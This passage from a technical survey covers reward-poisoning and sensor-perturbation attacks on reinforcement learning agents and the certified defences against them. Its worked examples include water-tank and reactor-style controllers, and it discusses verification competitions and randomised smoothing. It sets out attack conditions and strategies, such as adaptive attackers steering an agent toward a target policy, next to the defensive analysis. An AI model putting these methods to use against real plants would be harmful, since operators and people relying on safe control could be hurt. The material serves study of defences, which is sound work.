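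Huang and Zhu also give exact conditions that false costs must satisfy to produce a chosen policy. Solving them for the overflow policy shows that the attacker must be able to change costs by 17.66, which is half the lead and five times the guaranteed safe limit. The guarantee is correct but very cautious for this reservoir.

An attacker who can make larger changes may need access to only one state. Suppose the attacker falsifies costs only when the reservoir is full, reporting 9 for shutting the valve and 39 for opening it. The agent then learns to shut the valve when the reservoir is full and to open it at both other levels. It opens the valve even when the water is low because it has learned to avoid the high costs reported when the reservoir is full. Securing the cost signal at low water would not prevent this error.

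### Attackers who adapt to the learner

An attacker who can see the agent's Q-table can tailor each false reward to the agent's current estimates. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that the safe region also holds against this attacker. They compared the agent with two hypothetical agents, one that receives every reward raised by Δ and one that receives every reward lowered by Δ, and showed that the real agent's Q-values always stay between theirs. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action and to reduce its learning rate (the share of the old estimate that each update replaces) on a suitable schedule.

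Adaptive attacks can still do more harm than non-adaptive ones, even when Q-values stay close to their true values. The attacker can keep changing the errors in the Q-table, which raises the upper bound on value loss to 2Δ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.005, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because value loss cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also proved an upper threshold. The attacker can impose the whole target policy if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)g/2, where g is the largest lead the attacker has to overturn, and cannot impose it if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one for γ = 0.9 and 199 times for γ = 0.99.

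The thresholds were tested on a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. The agent should walk right to reach a goal, but the attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left end. The lower threshold for Δ was 0.0069 and the upper one was 0.132. Attacks succeeded with Δ = 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary. No tests used values between 0.0069 and 0.1, which make up most of the uncertain range on a logarithmic scale.

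The adaptive attackers' main advantage was speed. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the false rewards in advance and waits for the agent to discover them. With ε-greedy exploration, the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, because reaching a distant state may require many random moves in the same direction. An adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead the agent to each target state, starting with the most distant, and then teach it the wrong action there.

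Under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, the agent's policy differed from the target policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to 30 steps, and further training of the attacker reduced it to 13. Larger changes helped non-adaptive attackers only a little, so the difference in Δ does not explain most of the gap. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

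The theorem on fast attacks applies only when the attacker has few target states. Its limit on the attack's duration contains the factor

(number of actions / exploration rate)ᵏ

where k is the number of target states. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, the factor is 8,000 for three target states. Raising the exploration rate to 0.2 lowers it to 1,000. More exploration may therefore help this attacker finish sooner, even though it raises the total corruption needed in the bandit attacks.

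The agent's high learning rate also helped the attacker in these experiments. The fast attack changes a reward by enough to correct the agent's ranking immediately, and the required change is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The agent's rate was 0.9, so one update replaced most of the old estimate. At a rate of 0.01, the same correction would require a change 90 times as large.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions have large leads. Multiplying every reward by 10 increases the leads tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's Δ stays the same. An attacker who has taken over the reward channel can scale up the false rewards too.

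### An exact test for linear problems

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly when reward-poisoning attacks are possible in linear Markov decision processes. These processes extend linear bandits to many states, and both their rewards and their transition probabilities are weighted sums of features. Tabular Markov decision processes are the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

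Their test looks for false reward weights that give the target policy the largest possible margin, m, under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value is at least m higher than that of any other action.
- The rewards for target actions remain true, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent obeys.
- The false weights stay within a fixed overall size.

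The attack is possible exactly when the largest m is above zero. In that case, the attacker falsifies rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, and against an efficient learner the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, as it does for bandits. If the largest m is zero or negative, the corruption must grow at least in proportion to T. "Tight" in the paper's subtitle means that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, and does not refer to the exact amount of corruption an attack needs.

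An attack can be impossible when an agent controls a valve with two settings, half open and fully open. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent assumes that the reward is proportional to the opening. The attacker wants the valve half open. If the reward for half open stays at 0.3, the agent's estimate for fully open must be 0.6, so m is −0.3. The attacker can report very low rewards for fully open, but every true reward of 0.3 pushes the agent's estimates for both settings back up, so the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards for as long as the agent learns.

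An agent with a separate table entry for each valve setting has no such protection. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the valve is fully open, which puts the half-open setting ahead by 0.3. The plant is the same in both cases, so whether the attack is possible depends on the agent's features.

Computers can solve the test efficiently because the target policy is fixed, which makes every Q-value a weighted sum of the false reward weights. The only nonlinear condition is the limit on the size of those weights, so standard software for convex quadratic programs can find the best solution overall. In an example by Rangi and colleagues, where false rewards alone cannot impose a target policy, the test gives m = −0.1.

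This result is consistent with the thresholds for the five-state chain, because the attacker there is allowed to falsify rewards indefinitely, including those for target actions. An attacker with that freedom can sometimes impose a policy that fails the linear test. The impossibility proof shows only that one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, resists the attack, and another efficient learner might not.

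An attacker who does not know the environment can estimate it during the attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that, under additional conditions, the total corruption then grows at most as T to the power of ¾, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, this bound is about 32,000 units if the other factors equal 1, compared with 1,000 for an attack whose total corruption grows as √T.

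An experiment tested the prediction on three simulated nonlinear control tasks. A neural network first learned features that made each task approximately linear. Different training runs on the same task produced different sets of features, and the test classed some sets as attackable and others as robust. The experiment used 100 sets of each kind for each task, with up to 20,000 episodes of learning.

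| Task | Attacker's goal | Classed as attackable: attack reached its goal | Classed as robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The test usually predicted the outcome, but attacks succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases it had classified as robust. For a plant operator, this kind of error is more dangerous than a false alarm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accept that the theorem gives no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment.

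### Planning for rewards that may be false

An agent that suspects an attack can look for signs of it in the rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy best by a chosen margin. Their defence uses this assumption to infer which true rewards could have led to the observed ones, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those possibilities.

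Suppose an agent sees average rewards of 0.5 for pump A, 0.4 for pump B and 0.1 for pump C, and knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.1. Pump B trails A by exactly that margin, so it may really be better than A. The attacker had no reason to alter C. The attack that changes the rewards least would have raised A and lowered B by the same unknown amount x, so the true averages are 0.5 − x and 0.4 + x. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B earns 0.45 on average, whatever x is. If x is 0.3, an agent that always chose A would average 0.2, and one that always chose B would average 0.7.

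For larger problems, the defended policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the false ones. In a test with four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03, so the defence recovered about 59% of the loss.

The agent has to know the attacker's margin or a safe upper limit for it. If the attacker uses a margin of 0.2 and the agent allows for at most 0.1, nothing looks suspicious and the agent adopts the attacker's policy. If the agent allows for too large a margin, it may give up reward when there is no attack. Noise in the rewards also weakens the defence by hiding exact margins. When actions strongly affect later states, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's for some true rewards. Banihashem and colleagues studied only small tabular problems and left larger ones for future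 work.

### Deep networks

A deep Q-network does not satisfy the assumptions of the safe-region theorem. When values are stored in a table, raising one reward never lowers any learned value, which keeps the real agent between the two imaginary ones. In a network, however, an update for one state can raise or lower the values of others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn and describes how changes in values and in the policy reinforce each other. A false reward can therefore affect decisions in states unrelated to it in the real system.

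The leads are also unknown and often small. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update changed a DQN's top-rated action in about 10% of states on Atari games. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the figure was still about 5%. The median estimate from more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, had been that a 10% change would take 1,000 updates.

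The tabular theorem guarantees that an agent inside the safe region eventually settles on the best policy. A DQN may never settle, even without an attacker, so a theorem for it would have to limit value loss instead of counting changed actions. Such a limit must also include the network's own errors. If its Q-values differ by up to e from the correct ones for the false rewards, the best action is safe only if

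g > 2Δ/(1 − γ) + 2e

and nobody knows e for a large network.

Churn may also raise the attack cost. It makes the agent try different actions, and Schaul and colleagues found that many agents learned well with no random exploration after the first 2% of training. If churn never stopped, an attacker who has to falsify a reward each time the agent departs from the target policy would have to keep falsifying rewards. However, churn was lower where leads were larger, and a successful attack could create large leads for the target actions. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

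Training methods that widen the gaps between Q-values reduce churn, but they do not necessarily protect against poisoning, because the agent calculates those gaps from the false rewards. Schaul and colleagues reduced churn much more by freezing a network's features and training only a linear final layer. The linear test could apply approximately to such an agent. If the network is still learning its features, the attacker's rewards also help shape them, so features that were robust at the start may become attackable.

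*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for neural networks without using leads. It covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The method adds noise to training, using techniques from differential privacy, to limit how much any small group of records can influence the result. If poisoned records can at most double or halve the probability of every training outcome, and total rewards cannot be negative, the expected reward is at least half of what clean data would have given.

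In experiments, this guarantee of at least half the performance held with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method. It covers false observations and actions as well as false rewards. The baseline is an agent trained on clean data with the same noise, so the guarantee does not account for performance lost to the noise itself. The method does not cover an agent that gathers its own experience, because a false reward then changes which actions the agent tries next and what data it collects.

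## What can be certified for a controller that is already trained?

For most single decisions by a trained network, software can now prove either that no false reading within a stated limit changes the decision or that one does. In a 2026 competition, the best program settled 94% of such questions. Proofs that cover many decisions in a row are much weaker. They apply to small systems for a few seconds, or to attackers whose changes over a whole run add up to very little.

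A certificate applies to one trained policy and uses its final weights, so it can account for large weights that cancel each other, which the layer-norm bound ignores. But an engineer who wants to know whether a wider network would be safer has to train one, certify it, and repeat the certification after every update. The analysis that Behzadan and Munir asked for would let the engineer answer that question before training.

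### Bounding the output

Suppose a small network controls the water tank. It takes the gauge reading x and has two hidden units:

h₁ = relu(x − 40), h₂ = relu(x − 45)

d = 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 20

Here d is the network's rating for shutting the valve minus its rating for opening it. Like the simple policy, this network opens the valve when the reading is below 50 cm. At a reading of 54 cm, d is 4 and the valve shuts. Interval bound propagation checks whether a gauge error of up to 0.5 cm could change that decision.

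1. The true reading lies between 53.5 and 54.5.
2. So h₁ lies between 13.5 and 14.5, and h₂ between 8.5 and 9.5.
3. The lowest possible d combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂: 3 × 13.5 − 2 × 9.5 − 20 = 1.5. This is above zero, so the valve shuts whatever the error.

The same calculation works for any error below 0.8 cm, and the layer-norm bound gives almost the same limit, 0.78 cm. The true limit is 4 cm. The interval limit is too low because step 3 combines a value of h₁ from one reading with a value of h₂ from another, and these two values cannot occur together.

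A better method keeps each unit as a formula in x. Both units are active here, so d simplifies to x − 50 and the proof covers the full 4 cm. Units whose input could be either negative or positive are harder to handle. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) calls these units undecided. A verifier can enclose an undecided unit's output between two straight lines, which is fast but loses precision. It can also split the range of readings at the point where the unit switches on and bound each part separately. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer, but the number of parts can double with every undecided unit.

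An agent can also use these bounds while it runs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent computes the lowest Q-value each action could have, given the possible error in the reading, and takes the action with the highest such value. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies interval bounds to the Q-values of an agent that avoids radio jamming. Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, so they suit a fast controller. However, the guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the reward, which may be wrong.

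Zhang and colleagues certify the controller's action at a given state. If the top-rated action remains the top-rated one for all allowed observations, the attack changes neither the reward nor the transition at that step. Nobody can check every state this way, so in practice the certificate covers only the states tested.

If every step of a run has a certificate, the attack has no effect on that run. If even one step lacks a certificate, this guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may then reach states that nobody checked. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are about a million possible runs.

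### How large a network can software check?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 programs on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a trained network, a range of inputs and a property the output should have. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. A deliberately minimal program, which tries a standard attack and then linear bounds without splitting, found only 544 proofs. Some question sets leave out cases that simple linear bounds can prove, so the minimal program would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

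The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, for artificial logic puzzles that test the verifiers, to 138 million, for an image classifier. A quadrotor controller had 275 parameters, and a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks had 13,000 parameters and five inputs each. Another set, with up to 680,000 parameters, predicts settings for a power grid, and the verifiers check how far voltages, line flows and generator output can stray outside their limits when demand changes. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since some questions about the largest network allow only one pixel to change.

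The time limits averaged about 2.4 minutes per question. An hourly voltage controller, like the one Chung and Zhang attacked, could wait that long before each decision, but a game-playing agent could not.

Some cases remain undecided even with much longer time limits. The competition report gives results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For the standard network, the verifier certified 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The share of images on which the classifier resists every attack within that budget is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is safer.

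A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed program, 955 from an early prototype, and none from the runner-up, which an AI coding assistant wrote over two months. There may be more errors, because a false proof is detected only if another program finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a real controller rounds its numbers. The competition organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

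### Randomised smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it acts. The attacker has one budget, B, for the whole run. B limits the overall length of all the changes together (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the attacker can save it for the moments that matter most. If the noisy agent reaches some goal with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

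Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula works because a shift that is small compared with the noise hardly changes what the agent is likely to see.

The same formula already existed for classifiers, where the attacker chooses one shift before the noise is drawn, so the noisy input follows the same bell curve moved by at most B. An agent's attacker can choose later shifts after seeing the effects of earlier noise. For example, if the noise sends a Pong paddle the wrong way, the attacker can use the remaining budget at once, and otherwise save it. Because of this dependence, the observations taken together no longer follow a moved bell curve.

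Kumar and colleagues proved that this freedom does not help the attacker in the worst case.

1. An attacker who chooses at random does no better than one who follows the best fixed rule, so it is enough to consider fixed rules.
2. The noise is equally wide in every direction, so only the length of a shift matters. In the worst case, the attacker can therefore move the budget for the last altered step to the step before it without losing anything.
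3. Repeating this merges the whole attack into a single shift of length B in the first observation, and the classifier formula applies.

The result is also tight, because in some environments everything depends on the first observation.

In CartPole, for example, the highest score is 200. Kumar and colleagues tested agents over 10,000 episodes, with σ = 0.6 as one of the noise levels. Suppose the agent scores 200 in 95% of episodes at that noise level. Allowing for sampling error, its probability p of scoring 200 is at least 0.936, with 95% confidence. For an attack budget of B = 0.6, the lower bound on that probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.936) − B/σ) = Φ(1.53 − 1) ≈ 0.70. The agent therefore scores 200 in at least 70% of attacked episodes, and its average score is at least 140.

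| Budget for the whole episode, B | The same budget spread evenly over 200 steps | Certified average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 187 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 per step | 140 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 per step | 63 |
| 1.8 | 0.13 per step | 14 |

The method needs only simulated episodes, so the computation it needs does not depend on the structure of the network. Kumar and colleagues applied it to agents that play Pong and Freeway from 84 × 84 images, and to a controller with continuous actions. The guarantee assumes that the simulator matches the real system and that the agent keeps adding noise once deployed. In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to budgets that limit the sum of all changes. They found that more noise makes a policy more robust, but too much lowers its reward.

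The certificate's main weakness is long runs. It is informative for a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but vacuous for a full game to 21 points. The formula allows for environments where one early change spoils all later rewards, but a lost point in Pong hardly affects the next one. An attacker who repeats the same attack every round needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent cannot tolerate a matching increase in noise.

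### Training for a better certificate

Most certificates concern the average reward, which can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify a measure that counts bad outcomes more heavily:

(1/β) · log of the expected value of exp(β × total reward)

For β close to zero, this measure is the ordinary average, and a more negative β means more risk aversion. If a controller earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth, its average is 9, but the measure with β = −0.5 is 4.5.

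Li and colleagues also varied β during training, independently of the value used in the certificate. They tested a simulated moon landing, CartPole and a machine that wears out. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, particularly for larger attack budgets, even when the certificate concerned the plain average. On the moon landing, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Each curve comes from one trained policy, so chance may have affected the exact turning point, but the same rise and fall appeared in all three tasks.

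The machine example shows why moderate risk aversion helps. A repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 after, and the best policy is to repair it when wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold. If it repairs at a wear of 5 instead of 7, a reading that is too low by 1 delays the repair to a wear of 6, when failure is still less likely than at 7. An extremely cautious agent repairs so often that it spends more on repairs than it saves by preventing failures.

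The way the certificate is calculated may be another reason. For a budget on the sum of all changes, it allows for a total variation distance of up to 2Φ(budget/2σ) − 1 between attacked and normal runs. With the noise level used for the moon landing task, σ = 0.05, this distance is 0.68 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.99 for a budget of 0.25, and the tests used budgets up to 1. At a distance of 0.99, the certificate must cover an attacker who can turn all but the worst 1% of landings into the worst possible one. The certified value then depends almost entirely on the agent's worst landings, which risk-averse training improves even without an attacker.

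The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, which on its own would exclude most realistic attacks. For Gaussian noise, Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the result to attacks spread over many steps. It shows that such an attack cannot change the probability of any outcome more than a single shift of the first observation, with the same overall length, could.

### Following every possible state

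Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the controlled system could enter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which starts from a range of initial states, bounds what the network and the plant can do in one step, and uses the resulting set as the start of the next step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed.

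To account for false sensor readings, the calculation treats the sensor error as another unknown at each step. Suppose the tank starts between 48 and 52 cm and the gauge can be wrong by up to 1 cm. The valve could then open at any level below 51 cm and shut at any level of 49 cm or above.

1. Opening takes levels of 48–51 to 50–55, and shutting takes levels of 49–52 to 45–50. After one minute, the level is between 45 and 55.
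2. From there, opening takes 45–51 to 47–55, and shutting takes 49–55 to 45–53. The level is still between 45 and 55.

The set has stopped growing, so the water stays in this range however long the attack lasts. Such a result is rare for larger systems because each calculated set usually includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from those states as well, so the excess builds up.

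For this reason, most proofs cover a short period. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four programs worked on 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Task | State variables | Network | Period | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 seconds | 50 |
| Bring a cart on a spring to a target region | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 units | 5 seconds | 10 |
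| Drive a simple car to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 units | 10 seconds | 50 |

The starting ranges are narrow. For example, the simple car starts with a speed between 1.50 and 1.51. These three tasks also assume accurate sensors, so a proof would establish safety but not security. The computing time is modest at this scale. According to JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS*, the software package for reproducing one team's results, the full 2025 set of benchmarks takes no more than two hours to run.

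Reachability analysis also needs equations for the plant, and the proof applies to those equations. One of the four programs, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its result applies to a slightly different system from the benchmark's.

Controllers that rely on cameras are even harder to certify, because no simple equation gives the image for each state. One set of questions in the neural network competition avoids this problem for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A second network generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other conditions, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of thousands. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and an attacker who alters the camera feed can supply others.

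### Poisoned training data

All these certificates take the trained weights as given, so they do not show what the policy would have been without poisoning. *COPA* (2022) addresses this for agents that learn from recorded data. It divides the recordings into separate parts, trains one policy on each and has the policies vote on every action. Each poisoned recording belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote per action.

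If 35 of 50 policies vote to shut the valve and 15 vote to open it, each changed vote reduces the lead of 20 by 2. Nine poisoned recordings can change at most nine votes, which still leaves a lead of 2, so they cannot change the decision, whatever they contain. Splitting the recordings into more parts limits the influence of each recording, but it leaves each policy with less data, and the agent has to run every policy before it acts.

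COPA can also combine votes from several recent steps. This gave stronger certificates in Freeway, but counting only the current step's votes was often better in Breakout and a motorway driving task. Freeway had the most stable actions overall, followed by the driving task and then Breakout, so the certificate depends heavily on the task.

The number of poisoned recordings matters more here than the total number of altered observations. The Atari trigger attack altered only a tiny share of observations, but if an attacker spread that share over all the recordings, every part would contain some altered observations and the voting argument would guarantee nothing.

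Liu and colleagues, who add noise to training instead, offer separate guarantees for poisoned recordings and for poisoned single steps. Their method tolerates about ten times as many poisoned steps as poisoned recordings. Since a recording has about 1,000 steps, the guarantee for recordings covers far more corruption when the poisoned steps are concentrated in a few recordings, while the guarantee for steps covers more when they are scattered across many. The noise lowered the average reward on HalfCheetah from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on its strength. At the strongest setting, a guarantee of half the noisy agent's reward would be 43% of the average reward without noise.

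### How far are certificates from known attacks?

For single decisions, the gap between what has been proved and what has been attacked is now small. A verifier that finishes produces either a proof or a working attack, so a question stays open only when the verifier runs out of time. α,β-CROWN left 6% of questions open in the 2026 competition, although the competition's questions are not a random sample of real decisions.

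For whole runs, the best evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues. In CartPole and single-round Pong, the smoothed agents' certified score was higher than the score ordinary agents achieved under an actual attack, so the guarantee was strong enough to show that smoothing helped. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allowed for, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attacks were weak.

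The comparison looks much worse for the attacks that did the most damage in earlier experiments, because those altered every reading at every step. If a smoothed agent succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes, p is at least 0.9997. The formula then guarantees success in at least half of attacked episodes only if B is below 3.43σ.

| Attack | Overall size, B | Noise needed to guarantee success half the time |
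|---|---|---|
| Pong, every pixel changed by 1/255 for 100 steps | 3.3 | 245 times the change to each pixel |
| Ant, all 111 readings changed by 0.15 for 1,000 steps | 50 | 97 times the change to each reading |
| Tank, gauge wrong by 1 cm every minute for a day | 38 cm | 11 times the gauge error |

In Pong, the noise would have to be almost as large as the difference between black and white, and no agent could win every round with that much noise. On Ant, smoothing could not give a useful guarantee against changes of the size that defeated SA-PPO. In the tank, 11 cm of noise would regularly push the water out of its safe range even without an attacker. Yet the tank's 6 cm margin, which depends on how fast the water can rise and fall, holds indefinitely.

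## What must a bound include to protect a physical plant?

To protect a plant, a bound must limit the states the plant can reach, which a bound on lost reward does not do. The bound must therefore describe the plant as well as the network. The network's smoothness alone does not establish safety, because in some plants the smoother of two controllers is more vulnerable. Researchers have proved limits on reachable states for neural controllers, but only for plants with a few state variables. A simple backup controller can protect larger plants without any analysis of the network, provided the attacker cannot corrupt too many of the backup's sensors.

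### Lost reward and harm

Value loss is an average that discounts future rewards. Suppose a plant's controller earns a reward of up to 1 per minute, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an attack bursts a pressure vessel after 500 minutes, which ends production permanently. The value at the start of the attack falls by at most 0.66 out of 100, because rewards that far ahead count for little. A proof that no attack can lower the value by more than 1 would therefore not rule out this attack.

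Reward can even rise while an attack does harm, so anyone who monitors only the reward may see an improvement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained a simulated car to drive fast between two boundaries. The car earned reward for speed and incurred a separate cost whenever it crossed a boundary or broke a speed limit. The attacker could change each reading by up to 0.05 and chose the changes that would earn the car the most reward. Under attack, the average reward per run rose from 561 to 625, and the violation cost rose from 0.16 to 184.

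Attacks designed to reduce reward can fail to reveal an agent's vulnerability to safety violations. The maximal action difference attack lowered the agents' rewards but often kept them away from danger, and on one task it was less effective than random noise at causing violations. Defences designed to preserve reward can also leave this vulnerability in place. On a four-legged robot, the reward-maximising attack caused a violation cost of 121 for an ordinary agent and 123 for one trained with a smoothness penalty. Training against the new attacks reduced the cost to 5.3 or less, but the reward without an attack fell from 703 to about 600.

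*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with the smoothness penalty reducing the harm and adversarial training giving inconsistent protection. The attacker in that study had only recordings of the controller's safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. Because the two studies used different attackers, neither ranking reliably predicts what another attacker could do.

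Liu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the expected violation cost. The bound depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant and ε. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, it becomes vacuous once false readings can shift the action probabilities by about 0.25%. A tighter version would still limit only the average cost, which can be low even if one disaster occurs.

### The guarantee an operator needs

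Let S be the safe set, meaning all the states the operator can accept. For the water tank, these are levels from 40 to 60 cm. The operator needs the following guarantee:

for every permitted starting state and every permitted sequence of false readings, the state stays in S at every step.

The usual way to prove this is to find an invariant set inside S. Once the state is in an invariant set, it stays there whatever reading the attacker shows. For the tank's simple policy, the levels between 46 − ε and 54 + ε form such a set, which gives the 6 cm margin.

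### A plant that needs a firm controller

The tank's level does not run away by itself, but some plants are unstable. In a chemical reactor, for example, heat can speed up the reaction that produces it. A simple model of an unstable plant is

x′ = 1.1x + u

where x is the deviation from the target, x′ is the deviation one step later and u is the controller's correction. Without a correction, every deviation grows by 10% a step. Let the controller be u = −k(x + δ), where δ is the sensor error and is at most ε in size. Then

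x′ = (1.1 − k)x − kδ

The attacker can add up to kε to the deviation at each step, and each contribution then shrinks or grows by a factor of |1.1 − k| per step. If that factor is below 1, the contributions add up to a worst steady deviation of

kε / (1 − |1.1 − k|)

The gain, k, is also the controller's Lipschitz constant, so a lower gain means a smoother policy. The table also includes a stable plant, x′ = 0.9x + u, for comparison.

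| Gain, k | Worst deviation, unstable plant | Worst deviation, stable plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No limit | 0.50ε |
| 0.2 | 2ε | 0.67ε |
| 0.6 | 1.2ε | 0.86ε |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 1.38ε |
| 1.5 | 2.5ε | 3.75ε |

On the unstable plant, the controller with a gain of 0.2 is three times as smooth as the one with a gain of 0.6, but an attacker can push the plant much further from its target. The weaker controller corrects each error more slowly, so more errors accumulate. At a gain of 0.1, a constant false reading makes the deviation grow without limit, and below 0.1 the controller cannot stabilize the plant even with perfect sensors. On the stable plant, by contrast, a lower gain is always safer.

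A designer who knows only the network therefore cannot tell which of these controllers is safer. The coupling bound does not show this either, because it leaves out how the plant responds.

If the starting state is uncertain, no controller can guarantee keeping the unstable plant less than 1.1ε from its target, and only a better sensor would lower that limit. If two runs start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them grows by 10% a step. Until the gap exceeds 2ε, the attacker can show identical readings in both runs, so the controller cannot treat them differently. The gap can therefore reach 2.2ε, which puts at least one run 1.1ε or more from the target.

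### Stability and barrier proofs

Control theorists call the property that the gain of 0.6 provides input-to-state stability. As *Input-to-State Stable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) defines it, the distance from the target at time t is at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting state and fades to zero with time, and the other depends only on the largest disturbance. For the example, this means

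|x| after t steps ≤ 0.5ᵗ × |starting deviation| + 1.2ε

The second term is the one to compare with the safe set in the long run.

Many of these theorems cover disturbances that act directly on the state, whereas a false sensor reading acts through the controller's command. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows how to convert command errors into equivalent disturbances for networks that imperfectly imitate another controller. If a one-unit change in the command changes the next state by at most L, a command error of e is equivalent to a disturbance of at most Le. The same conversion works for sensor attacks. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is K, a sensor error of ε changes the command by at most Kε, which is equivalent to a disturbance of at most LKε. When a policy switches abruptly, K is too large for this conversion to be useful.

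The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the state returns to the target. Under a persistent attack, V only has to fall when the state is outside a small region around the target. With a gain of 0.6, V = |x| works because its next value is at most 0.5V + 0.6ε, which is less than V whenever the deviation exceeds 1.2ε. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) gives a similar condition for plants controlled by ReLU networks and uses convex optimisation to search for a suitable V.

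A barrier function, B, proves only that the state stays in a set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) requires B to be negative everywhere outside the safe set. Wherever B is zero or more, some available command must limit how fast B falls, and the limit tightens as B approaches zero. At the edge of this region, where B is zero, that command stops B from falling, so the state need never leave. This proves that a safe command exists, but the network may choose a different one. The plant therefore also needs a safety filter to replace unsafe commands, and a standard filter relies on having the true state.

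### How large a plant can a proof cover?

An early proof came close to the operator's guarantee. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) gives a four-step method for proving limits on a plant's state that hold for all time, under every sequence of false readings within a perturbation budget.

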